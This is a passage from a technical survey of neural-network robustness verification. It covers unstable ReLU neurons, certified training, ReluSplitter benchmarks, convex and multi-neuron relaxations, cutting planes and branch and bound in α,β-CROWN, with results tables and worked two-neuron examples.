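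On the small network, verification time followed the number of stable neurons less closely. PGD training left almost as many stable neurons as consistency training did, but verification took 3.5 times as long. It was also slower than after TRADES, which left less than half as many stable neurons. The PGD-trained network was the least robust of the four, and robustness is hard to prove on images where a network is barely robust, because when the margin is only slightly positive, a loose lower bound on it can fall below zero.

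The stability penalty did worse in this comparison than in the original experiments, and it produced fewer stable neurons than ordinary adversarial training did. Liu and colleagues used default settings, whereas Xiao and colleagues had searched for a suitable penalty weight for each data set and radius. This may explain part of the gap.

Combining training methods sometimes made more neurons stable but reduced the share of images proved robust. When Liu and colleagues added consistency training to PGD training on another small network, the stable share of neurons at ε = 0.2 rose from 65.7% to 93.8%, but the share of images proved robust fell from 86.7% to 76.7%. The average verification time halved. The network had become less robust, so fewer images could be proved robust. The attack failed on 81.9% of images, down from 91.8%, and test accuracy fell by 3.9 points. On the large network, by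 contrast, adding consistency training to the stability penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 1.5% to 88.5% and lowered accuracy by half a point.

A high share of stable neurons is also not always enough for verification to succeed. At ε = 0.3, 52.5% of the large network's neurons were stable after consistency training, compared with almost none after the other methods, but α,β-CROWN did not prove the network robust on any image. The other 47.5% can still be thousands of unstable neurons in a network of this size.

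### Certified training

The loss in certified training contains no term for unstable neurons. The best current methods use interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the loss. Narrower intervals lower this bound and make it easier to show that a neuron is stable. This is consistent with what Tjeng and colleagues found when they compared two small convolutional networks: certified training left far fewer unstable neurons than adversarial training did.

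Researchers usually judge certified training by two other measures: test accuracy and certified accuracy, the share of images for which a complete verifier proves robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that most methods have a setting that trades one for the other. MTL-IBP, one of the leading methods, minimises a weighted average:

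w · (certified loss) + (1 − w) · (adversarial loss)

The certified loss covers the whole box, while the adversarial loss covers only the worst point that an attack finds. A larger w favours provable robustness but usually lowers test accuracy. SABR, another leading method, balances the two by applying interval propagation to a smaller box around the point that the attack finds.

Certified training therefore doesn't reduce accuracy by a fixed amount. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the best settings of each method and compared the resulting trade-offs. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at large radii. SABR generally did better where test accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Complete verification was too slow to run at every step of the search, so they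 used a faster, incomplete verifier to choose among settings.

Current networks are far more accurate than those of 2018 and have higher certified accuracy. The table compares the networks trained with the stability penalty to MTL-IBP networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, all on CIFAR-10. The newer runs used larger networks, a different verifier and a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image instead of 120.

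| Training | ε | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability penalty, 2018 | 2/255 | 61.12% | 45.93% | 1.86% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| MTL-IBP, wider network | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Stability penalty, 2018 | 8/255 | 40.45% | 20.27% | 2.47% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| MTL-IBP, wider network | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

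At 2/255, the wider network had 1.8 points higher test accuracy, but α,β-CROWN proved fewer images robust and timed out more than twice as often. Kaulen, who proposed these networks for the competition, calls complete verification a growing bottleneck for certified training, because a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

The competition benchmark built from these networks has 60 instances, ten from each of the four MTL-IBP networks in the table and ten from each of two others. In an earlier run with a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN solved four of each ten within 100 seconds, solved three more within the limit, and timed out on the other three. α,β-CROWN also had the best result in 2026, solving 38 of the 60. SuperSimple, which uses α-CROWN bounds and never splits, found 11 counterexamples and proved nothing. Its bounds would have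 been exact if every neuron had been stable, so many of these instances probably still have unstable neurons that matter to the proof, even though certified training makes networks easier to verify.

### Turning a stable neuron into unstable ones

Retraining a network to change its number of unstable neurons also changes its function and margins, so retraining can't isolate the effect of instability. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) introduced ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable neurons to a trained network without changing its function. The new network therefore satisfies the same properties as the original and has the same counterexamples.

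Their example is a small network with inputs x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. One of its three hidden neurons has pre-activation z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, which lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always on. ReluSplitter picks a number inside this range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

a = max(z − 4.5, 0)

b = max(4.5 − z, 0)

h = max(a − b + 4.5, 0)

The pre-activation of a lies between −1.5 and 2.5 and that of b between −2.5 and 1.5, so both neurons are unstable. The merging neuron h restores the original value z, because a − b equals z − 4.5 for every z from 3 to 7. At z = 3, a is 0 and b is 1.5, so h = 3. At z = 7, a is 2.5 and b is 0, so h = 7.

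The network's other two neurons were already unstable, so it now has four unstable neurons, and the limit on activation patterns rises from 4 to 16. The neurons a and b are never on together, and both output zero only at z = 4.5. At every other value of z, exactly one of them is on, so at most 8 of the 16 patterns can occur.

The replacement also loosens the relaxation. In the original network, the verifier could treat the neuron's output as exactly z. Now, at z = 4.5, the triangles allow a and b to each be anywhere from 0 to 0.94, although both are actually 0. As a result, h can range from 3.56 to 5.44. A single split removes this error if the verifier then recomputes its limits. If a is on, z is at least 4.5, which forces b off. But the verifier may have to split and recompute for many replaced neurons at once.

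The merging neuron sits in a new layer. If ReluSplitter replaces several neurons in one layer, their merging neurons share one new layer. Each neuron that the tool doesn't replace needs an extra neuron to carry its value through the new layer unchanged. In a convolutional layer, many positions in the image share one filter, so the tool has to replace the whole filter and choose the number that makes as many positions as possible unstable.

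### How much the added neurons slow verifiers

A larger network could be slower to verify even if the new neurons are stable. Li and Nguyen therefore built a second version of each network for comparison, with the same number of extra neurons and the same extra layer. In this version, the two replacement neurons compute fixed fractions of z, such as 0.3z and 0.7z, and the merging neuron adds them. If the original neuron was always on, both replacements are too.

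They started from instances in earlier competitions that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, and allowed three times as long for the modified versions. In the first layer, they replaced the always-on neurons of fully connected networks and all the filters of convolutional networks. The table gives running times as multiples of the time on the original network, so 1 means no change. The paper subtracts 1 from these figures and calls the result the slowdown. MNIST_FC contains digit classifiers, while Oval21 and SRI_ResNet contain convolutional networks for CIFAR-10.

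| Benchmark | Verifier | Same size, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 | 57 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 | 6.7 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 4.9 |
| MNIST_FC | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 | 150 |
| MNIST_FC | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 | 20 |
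| MNIST_FC | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 | 66 |
| MNIST_FC | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 | 55 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 | 26 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 | 46 |
| SRI_ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 | 186 |
| SRI_ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 | 79 |

Size alone usually made little difference to verification time, and Marabou was faster on the enlarged digit classifiers than on the originals. With unstable replacements, the average time on those classifiers was 6 to 13 times the original. Since all versions compute the same function and have the same correct answers, this is stronger evidence that unstable neurons cause the slowdown than a comparison of differently trained networks would be.

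The medians are much lower than the means. Many instances were so easy that starting the program and loading the network took most of the time, and a few extra splits added little. Harder instances slowed down more, but the time limit hides part of their slowdown. On the 41 digit instances, Marabou timed out on 13 ReluSplitter versions, α,β-CROWN on three, nnenum on one and NeuralSAT on none. Li and Nguyen reran 55 timeouts from the two convolutional benchmarks with a limit of 20 minutes, and only seven finished.

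α,β-CROWN did not slow down on ACAS Xu at all. On these networks a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons, which may make added unstable neurons less important.

The control for size is not perfect either. On SRI_ResNet, α,β-CROWN took four times as long on the same-size networks as on the originals, and timed out on some instances that it solved quickly in both other versions. In convolutional networks, the replaced filters also cover positions where the original neuron was unstable. Multiplying the pre-activation there by 0.3 and by 0.7 turns one unstable neuron into two, so the same-size version also adds some unstable neurons. ReluSplitter also multiplies the weights of its unstable pair by random factors, which Li and Nguyen note can loosen some kinds of bounds.

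The size of the slowdown may not carry over to ordinary networks. ReluSplitter adds unstable neurons in pairs, and the next layer's result is correct only if terms from the two neurons cancel exactly. This is hard for methods that relax each neuron separately, because the errors from both relaxations combine in that layer. An unstable neuron that arises in training may have little influence on the margin, and a verifier can often leave it relaxed. The experiment shows that added instability can make verification much slower, but it doesn't measure how much time a typical unstable neuron adds.

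### ReluSplitter in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter instances, some with original networks and some with rewritten ones. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN both solved all 120, proving 96 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 24. ACT proved 90 of the true properties, NeuralSAT 84, PyRAT 70, Bright 58 and NNV 51. SuperSimple proved 28 without splitting, and n2v proved nine. The published totals combine original and rewritten networks, so they don't show how much of the difficulty ReluSplitter added.

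The tools differed much less on the false properties. Seven tools, including SuperSimple and n2v, found all 24 counterexamples. An attack only has to run the network and follow its gradients, and rewriting a neuron in this way does not change the network's outputs.

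## The limit of approximating neurons one at a time

A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately loses accuracy on ordinary layers as well as on ReluSplitter's paired neurons. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how close such a verifier's bound can get to the true value when every unstable neuron gets its best separate relaxation and the resulting linear program is solved exactly.

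### The best bound from separate relaxations

For one ReLU with limits l and u, the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the function's graph, so no convex relaxation of that neuron alone can be tighter. CROWN and Fast-Lin keep only one lower line and one upper line, which can make the bound looser. Other verifiers solve a dual problem, raising a lower bound on the margin by adjusting multipliers instead of minimising the margin directly. Salman and colleagues proved that these verifiers are subject to the same limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier.

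LP-ALL is a verifier built to find the limit of approximating neurons one at a time. It goes layer by layer, using linear programs to compute lower and upper bounds on every neuron, with all earlier neurons relaxed to triangles. It then solves one more linear program for each rival class. LP-ALL was compared with LP-GREEDY, a fast method that chooses its slopes by a fixed rule.

LP-ALL is too slow for everyday use. By the paper's estimate, verifying a network of 10,000 neurons on ten images requires solving about 100,000 linear programs, which takes 11 days at ten seconds each. The whole study solved roughly 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

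### How much of the gap remained

Salman and colleagues first compared the two methods with MIPVerify, the exact integer-programming verifier, which they gave an hour per problem. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Not robust" is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which MIPVerify found a counterexample. The other columns give the share that each method failed to prove robust.

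| Training | ε | Not robust | Not proved by MIPVerify | Not proved by LP-ALL | Not proved by LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
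| Certified | 0.3 | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the third row, the true share of non-robust images lies between 4.18% and 5.78%. LP-GREEDY's figure is 8 to 9 percentage points too high, and LP-ALL removes only 3.4 of those points. More than half of the error therefore comes from relaxing the neurons separately, and choosing better slopes could not remove that part. In the fourth row, LP-ALL proved 38% of the test images robust and MIPVerify proved 66%, even though MIPVerify ran out of time on many others.

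For a network with certified training, by contrast, LP-ALL is within a third of a percentage point of the exact answer at ε = 0.3. But that network misclassifies 39% of unmodified images, so the tight bound is of limited use. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not prevent training networks that are easy to verify.

They also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify, using ten digits and ten colour photographs, and compared it with the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded. The attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one for digit classifiers with normal or adversarial training, and about 1.5 to 2 times for the photograph classifiers. The true radius lies between the two, so these ratios overstate how loose the relaxation is. Untrained networks with random weights had similar gaps, which suggests that training is not the main cause.

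### How errors build up through the layers

The gap was larger in deeper networks. In adversarially trained digit classifiers with 100 neurons per layer, LP-ALL's radius was typically 33% smaller than the attack's with two hidden layers and 64% smaller with nine. The shortfall rose from 46% to 57% after normal training, and from 21% to 26% after certified training. With only ten images, the exact figures are uncertain, but the shortfall was larger in the deeper network under all three training methods.

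To see how this happens in the two-neuron network, suppose that f = 0.5 + h₁ − h₂ is the pre-activation of a neuron in a further layer instead of the final margin. At ε = 4, f actually ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so the new neuron is always on. But from the triangles for neurons 1 and 2, the verifier can prove only that f lies between −0.25 and 2.25. It therefore treats the new neuron as unstable and approximates it with another triangle, which allows the neuron's output to be up to 0.225 too high. Any neuron that depends on it is affected by this error as well as the earlier ones.

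Salman and colleagues list this build-up as one source of looseness, along with the error that each unstable neuron adds and the failure to account for how neurons in the same layer are related.

### One constraint on both neurons

The bound of −0.25 arose because the triangles allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.75 at x = −1, although h₁ is never smaller than h₂ in the real network. Adding h₁ ≥ h₂ to the linear program rules this point out and gives

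f = 0.5 + h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.5

This is the exact minimum. Both neurons are still unstable, and the verifier didn't have to split either of them.

A verifier needs a way to find such constraints. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, proposed k-ReLU, which relaxes k neurons of a layer together. For the two neurons here, it works as follows:

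1. Bound z₁, z₂, their sum and their difference. Linear bound propagation shows that z₁ − z₂ is exactly 1.
2. Go through the combinations of on and off. If both neurons are on, h₁ − h₂ = 1. If only neuron 1 is on, h₁ − h₂ = z₁, which is at least 0. If both are off, h₁ − h₂ = 0. Neuron 2 can't be on alone, because z₁ would then be at least 1.
3. Compute the convex hull of these cases, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all, and add its constraints to the linear program.

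All the possible cases satisfy h₁ ≥ h₂, so the convex hull does too.

### Larger groups

The amount of computation grows quickly with group size. A group of k neurons has 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, and k-ReLU computes 3ᵏ − 1 bounds on sums and differences of their pre-activations. Two neurons have 4 combinations and 8 bounds, while five have 32 combinations and 242 bounds. Computing the convex hull can also take exponential time in k. Singh and colleagues therefore compute it directly only for groups of two or three, and combine the constraints of smaller subsets for larger groups. They group the neurons whose triangles have the largest areas, because a joint relaxation can remove the most error there.

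One experiment measured the gain from relaxing neurons jointly on a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.015. The verifier computes a range for each of the ten output scores, and these ranges together form a ten-dimensional box. Relaxing each neuron separately gave a box with a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴. Relaxing neurons in pairs reduced the volume to 5.1 × 10⁷, and relaxing them in groups of three reduced it to 3.0 × 10⁵. If the reduction is spread evenly over the ten scores, each range became about 5 times narrower with pairs and 8 times narrower with groups of three. Most of the gain came from moving from single neurons to pairs.

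PRIMA, a later method partly by the same researchers, approximates the convex hulls so that it can handle more groups. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) tested ERAN, a verifier that combines PRIMA with an integer program for part of the network. On a small convolutional digit classifier at ε = 0.12, ERAN proved 73.2% of the images robust in an average of 38 seconds, and β-CROWN proved 71.6%. No verifier could have proved more than ERAN, because all the other images were misclassified or had known counterexamples. The integer program contributed to this result, so it is unclear how much was due to PRIMA. On a larger photograph classifier, ERAN proved only 11% of the images robust and β-CROWN 18%.

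### Joint constraints inside a search

Ferrari and colleagues built MN-BaB, which adds PRIMA's constraints to a branch-and-bound search. Solving a linear program for every subproblem would be slow, so MN-BaB attaches a multiplier γ ≥ 0 to each joint constraint and keeps using bound propagation. In the two-neuron network, h₂ − h₁ is never positive, so adding γ(h₂ − h₁) to f can never raise it. Any lower bound on the following expression is therefore also a lower bound on f:

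f + γ(h₂ − h₁) = 0.5 + (1 − γ)(h₁ − h₂)

The triangles alone give h₁ − h₂ ≥ −0.75. For γ between 0 and 1, the bound is therefore 0.5 − 0.75(1 − γ). It is −0.25 at γ = 0, 0.125 at γ = 0.5, and 0.5, which is exact, at γ = 1. MN-BaB finds good multipliers by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for slopes, and every value it tries gives a valid bound.

In experiments, tighter bounds took longer to compute. Ferrari and colleagues verified two photograph classifiers with the same architecture on 100 images each at ε = 1/255. They trained one with light regularisation, which leaves a network harder to verify, and the other with heavy regularisation. The table gives the share of images proved robust and the average time per image. All the verifiers that split use the same splitting rule.

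| Splits | Joint constraints | Light regularisation | Heavy regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30%, 0.4 s | 58%, 0.7 s |
| No | Yes | 39%, 13.2 s | 61%, 4.1 s |
| Yes | No | 42%, 247.1 s | 61%, 78.3 s |
| Yes | Yes | 47%, 212.8 s | 63%, 65.5 s |

Without splits, adding joint constraints made the verifier 33 times slower on the lightly regularised network but let it prove nine more images robust. On the other network, joint constraints alone proved as many images robust as splits alone, and took about a twentieth of the time.

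When the verifier does split, tighter bounds mean fewer subproblems. In these tests, joint constraints reduced the number of subproblems needed for the same bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the average time fell by only about 15%, partly because each bound took longer to compute. The averages also understate the gain, because images that reached the time limit with both methods add the same large amount to each average. On individual hard images, joint constraints together with a splitting rule designed for them were up to 33 times faster.

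The extra precision was not worthwhile on small networks. ERAN proved more images robust than MN-BaB did on three of the smaller classifiers, where an integer program could still handle most of the difficult cases. MN-BaB did best on larger networks with many unstable neurons, where each split settles only a small part of the problem.

### Joint bounds for two or three neurons

A verifier can also limit computing time by relaxing only a few neurons jointly. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, added this option to Marabou. Their method scores the unstable neurons much as a splitting rule would, then computes joint bounds for the best two or three instead of splitting them. It uses these joint bounds to tighten the bounds on the other neurons, and can repeat the process up to ten times before the search starts. Marabou then goes back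 to relaxing neurons separately, because repeating the joint calculation in every subproblem would take too long.

Each joint bound limits a sum or difference of the chosen neurons' relaxation errors. There are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 such combinations for d neurons, which gives 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, the method computes a bound in each of the 2ᵈ on-off cases and keeps the loosest, so the result holds in all of them.

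Shmuel and Katz compared three versions of Marabou on 344 robustness questions about digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours each.

| Joint bounds | Solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 751 s |
| Two or three chosen neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Groups covering nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Using joint bounds for nearly all the neurons was worse than using none, because most runs reached the time limit. The one exception was a network that multiplies neuron values together, where this version solved all 36 questions, compared with 29 for the version that used them for only some neurons and 10 for plain Marabou. The average times are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of solved questions.

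The partial version had its largest advantage on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where it solved 98 of 100 questions and plain Marabou solved 33. It was slower than plain Marabou on many easy questions, which did not need the tighter bounds. Most of the test networks used the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, and others mixed ReLUs with other functions. None was an ordinary ReLU classifier, so the gain on standard ReLU networks may differ.

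### Cutting planes

The constraint h₁ ≥ h₂ is a cutting plane, a linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any real solution. Integer-programming solvers have long used cutting planes to reduce the number of splits. k-ReLU and PRIMA search for them within one layer, but a cutting plane can involve neurons from any layers and the binary variables that record whether neurons are on.

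*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which accepts any such constraint and enforces it with a multiplier, as MN-BaB does. An integer-programming solver looks for these constraints, called cutting planes, on CPUs while a GPU runs the search. On oval21, a set of small image classifiers, GCP-CROWN proved twice as many properties as the best tool in the 2021 competition. Each cutting plane adds a multiplier to tune, but the main limit is that the solver finds few useful cutting planes in time when the network is large.

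BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, gets its constraints from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that turns neuron A on, B off and C on. No counterexample can have this combination, so the binary variables of any counterexample satisfy

a_A + (1 − a_B) + a_C ≤ 2

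This constraint doesn't help yet, because every other subproblem in the same search already differs in at least one of the three neurons. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons that are unnecessary for the proof. If the proof also works without C, the constraint becomes a_A ≤ a_B, so B must be on wherever A is on, which can shorten the search in many other subproblems. Testing which neurons can be dropped takes extra bound computations but no outside solver. BICCOS found hundreds of useful constraints per search and solved more instances than earlier methods, including on networks too large for GCP-CROWN's solver.

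### What joint relaxations can and cannot do

Relaxing more neurons together tightens the bounds, but even relaxing a whole layer at once does not always make them exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved this with the same two neurons, h₁ = max(x + 1, 0) and h₂ = max(x, 0), for x between −1 and 1. A second layer computes

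g = 2|h₁ − 1| + 2|h₂ − 0.5|

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs. As x rises from −1 to 1, the pair (h₁, h₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The smallest value of g along this path is 1. But any convex set that contains both (0, 0) and (2, 1) also contains the midpoint (1, 0.5), where g = 0. A verifier that passes a convex set from one layer to the next can't exclude this point, however many neurons it considers together, so it can't prove that g is positive. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

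Constraints that span several layers don't remove the problem either. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two parts of the network are too far apart for any one constraint to connect them. For any fixed fraction below 100%, a relaxation that covers only that fraction of the layers at a time is inexact for some network. This theorem concerns specially built networks and doesn't predict how large the error will be in a trained one. A relaxation of the entire network can be exact, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that computing the tightest one is no easier than the original verification problem.

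Mao and colleagues also proved that joint relaxations have a real advantage. Any continuous, piecewise linear function can be written as some ReLU network whose range a joint relaxation of each layer computes exactly. Separate triangles can't do this even for the larger of two numbers. That function can be written as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle for the single unstable neuron gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle omits the constraint that the neuron's output never exceeds 1 − x₂, which follows from x₁ ≤ 1. k-ReLU doesn't capture this constraint either, because it groups only unstable neurons and the constraint links the neuron to one of its inputs.

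*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* uses constraints of this type. Its method still relaxes one neuron at a time, but as a function of all the neuron's inputs instead of only their weighted sum z. The fast version of the method gives tighter bounds than the best possible method based on triangles. The barrier that Salman and colleagues measured therefore comes from describing each neuron by z alone, and a verifier can get past it without grouping neurons. According to Ferrari and colleagues, neither approach is always tighter in theory, but grouping neurons has worked better in experiments.

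Relaxing neurons separately can require far more subproblems than relaxing them jointly. Mao and colleagues show that, for a network that computes the largest of d numbers, a search with separate relaxations needs 2^(d−1) subproblems to guarantee an exact answer, while the best joint relaxation of each layer needs only one. With 11 numbers, that is 1,024 subproblems instead of one. The comparison assumes that the search with separate relaxations continues until every neuron is stable. A robustness proof can stop as soon as every lower bound is positive, so the difference in practice is usually smaller. Mao and colleagues recommend using joint relaxations to bound the subproblems of a branch-and-bound search, because no fixed relaxation that covers less than the whole network is always exact.

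## Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition according to *Clip-and-Verify*, uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into subproblems and computes a lower bound on the margin in each one. It closes the subproblems where the bound is positive and splits the others again. Every split removes some of the approximation, so the search can finish a proof that no single relaxation completes.

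### One run from start to finish

α,β-CROWN starts a search only when quicker methods fail. In tests by Davis and colleagues, it first attacked the network, then bounded the margin over the whole input box, and searched if neither step gave an answer. With its standard settings it solved 617 instances from six sets of image classifiers, and 411 of these were proofs that needed the search. On one CIFAR-10 network, only 19 of the 59 solved instances did.

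The whole run looks like this:

```
attack the network; if this finds a counterexample, return it
compute l and u for every neuron and a lower bound on the margin
if the bound is positive, return "proved"
open = [the whole problem]
while open is not empty and time remains:
    take a batch of subproblems from open
    choose an unstable neuron in each and split on it
    bound the margin in all the new subproblems together
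    drop the subproblems with a positive bound
    put the others back in open
if open is empty, return "proved"; otherwise return "unknown"
```

α-CROWN computes the first bounds, tuning the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent. The verifier then normally keeps the limits l and u of the hidden neurons fixed and improves only the bound on the margin, because hidden neurons far outnumber outputs and recomputing all their limits would take too long. *Clip-and-Verify* gives the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recomputing the limits can take 10 seconds for a single subproblem.

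The subproblems in a batch share the same weights and differ only in which neurons are fixed, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of them at once. In 2017, Reluplex made three or four splits per second on the ACAS Xu networks. In the experiments for *Clip-and-Verify*, α,β-CROWN processed about 25,000 subproblems per second on the same networks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since α,β-CROWN ran on newer hardware and splits the input box instead of the neurons on these networks.

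### Split constraints without linear programs

A split fixes a neuron as on or off, which also restricts the inputs. In the two-neuron network, switching neuron 1 off sets h₁ to 0 and restricts the inputs to x ≤ −1. Plain bound propagation uses h₁ = 0 but not the restriction on x, because it minimises over the whole input box. A linear program could include the restriction, but solving one for every subproblem would be slow.

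β-CROWN handles the restriction with a multiplier instead. At ε = 4, with neuron 1 off and neuron 2 relaxed, bound propagation gives f ≥ −0.75x − 1. This falls to −5.5 at x = 6, an input that isn't even in the subproblem. Every input that is in the subproblem satisfies x + 1 ≤ 0, so adding β(x + 1) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression there:

f ≥ −0.75x − 1 + β(x + 1)

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a valid bound for the subproblem. It equals 7β − 5.5 up to β = 0.75 and 0.5 − β beyond that. Gradient ascent raises β from 0 to 0.75, which improves the bound from −5.5 to −0.25. In the other subproblem, where neuron 1 is on, β = 0.25 improves the bound from −0.5 to −0.25.

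The verifier gives each split neuron its own multiplier β and tunes these multipliers together with the slopes α. One set of experiments in *Clip-and-Verify* used only 20 gradient steps.

Multipliers can also eliminate subproblems that contain no inputs. The earlier search by Xu and colleagues needed a linear-programming solver for these. With neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on, adding β(x + 1) with β = 1 changes the bound from 0.5 − x to 1.5 for every x, so the verifier can drop the subproblem.

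### Why the search stays far below 2^U

A search rarely comes near the worst case of 2^U activation patterns for U unstable neurons. On a set of CIFAR-100 classifiers (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes), β-CROWN explored an average of 1,536 subproblems for each image it proved robust, fewer than the 2,047 in a complete tree over ten neurons.

When the bound on a branch is positive, the verifier can close the whole branch without splitting the remaining unstable neurons. For example, if 100 neurons are unstable and the bound becomes positive after three splits, the verifier doesn't have to examine the 2⁹⁷ activation patterns below that point.

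A split can also make other neurons stable. *Clip-and-Verify* gives an example with input x₁ between −1 and 2 and input x₂ between −2 and 1. Its two neurons have the pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, between −2 and 22

z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, between −13 and 5

Switching neuron 1 off requires 7x₂ ≥ x₁ + 6. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ must be at least 5/7, and since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ can be at most 1. Within these narrower ranges z₂ is never above −2.7, so neuron 2 is off too, and a single split has settled both neurons. The output is h₁ − h₂, which is therefore 0 in this subproblem, as the property f ≥ 0 requires. (The paper stops there, but the property fails in the other subproblem, where the input (2, 1) gives −1.)

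The averages don't show how much the search varies between images. On a CIFAR-10 network tested by Li and colleagues, one version of α,β-CROWN explored a median of 52 branches per image but a mean of 63,474, because most images needed little or no search and a few needed a very large one.

### Choosing the neuron to split

In the two-neuron network, splitting on neuron 2 finishes the proof, but splitting on neuron 1 while keeping the old limits for neuron 2 leaves the verifier with two problems without improving the bound.

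BaBSR, a standard branching rule introduced by Bunel and colleagues, uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would help. Part of a neuron's score is the largest gap between its upper line and the ReLU, u|l|/(u − l), times the weight with which that line lowers the margin. Neuron 1 scores zero because h₁ has a positive weight, so the bound doesn't use its upper line. Neuron 2 scores 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the rule correctly picks it.

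Filtered smart branching (FSB), the usual rule in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR to shortlist splits. It then computes the bounds for each one and chooses the split with the best result. This takes longer than using BaBSR alone, but the final choice is based on computed bounds rather than estimates.

Davis and colleagues extend this idea by looking two splits ahead. Their rule simulates a split on each of 15 candidates, then a further split in each half. The verifier has to prove both halves, so the rule favours candidates that make progress in both. It scores progress of a and b in the two halves as ab/(a + b + 1), which gives 2.3 for 5 and 5 but only 0.8 for 9 and 1. Lookahead takes time, so α,β-CROWN used it only for the first five rounds, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems, and then returned to FSB.

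On the instances that needed a search, lookahead reduced the time by 15% to 24% on average, depending on the benchmark, and raised the number solved from 411 to 413. Using it for only one round worked about as well. In Marabou, lookahead raised the number solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47.

The simulated splits can also reveal stable neurons. If a neuron is on in both halves of a simulated split, it is on in the whole subproblem, whichever neuron the verifier chooses to split. Using this information in Marabou reduced the average time on a benchmark of networks for computer systems from 148 to 115 seconds, but made no difference on another benchmark.

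Li and colleagues choose which neuron to split using a point where the relaxed network violates the property but the real one does not. Finding the worst such point requires solving a linear program, so their tool uses a quicker substitute, setting each input coordinate to the end of its range that makes the linear bound on the margin smaller. It then scores each neuron by the error of its upper line at that point, multiplied by the neuron's weight in the bound. The score ignores errors in the lower lines because α-CROWN can reduce those by tuning the slopes, while only a split can improve an upper line.

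The substitute point is always a corner of the box, which can make it uninformative. In the two-neuron network, the corners are x = −2 and x = 6, where neuron 2's upper line touches the ReLU. Both neurons score zero at either corner, although the scores at the linear program's point, x = −1, clearly single out neuron 2. With many inputs, a corner of the box usually doesn't put every neuron at an end of its range, so the scores can still differ between neurons.

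The table shows the mean number of branches and the mean time per image for the three rules, all inside α,β-CROWN.

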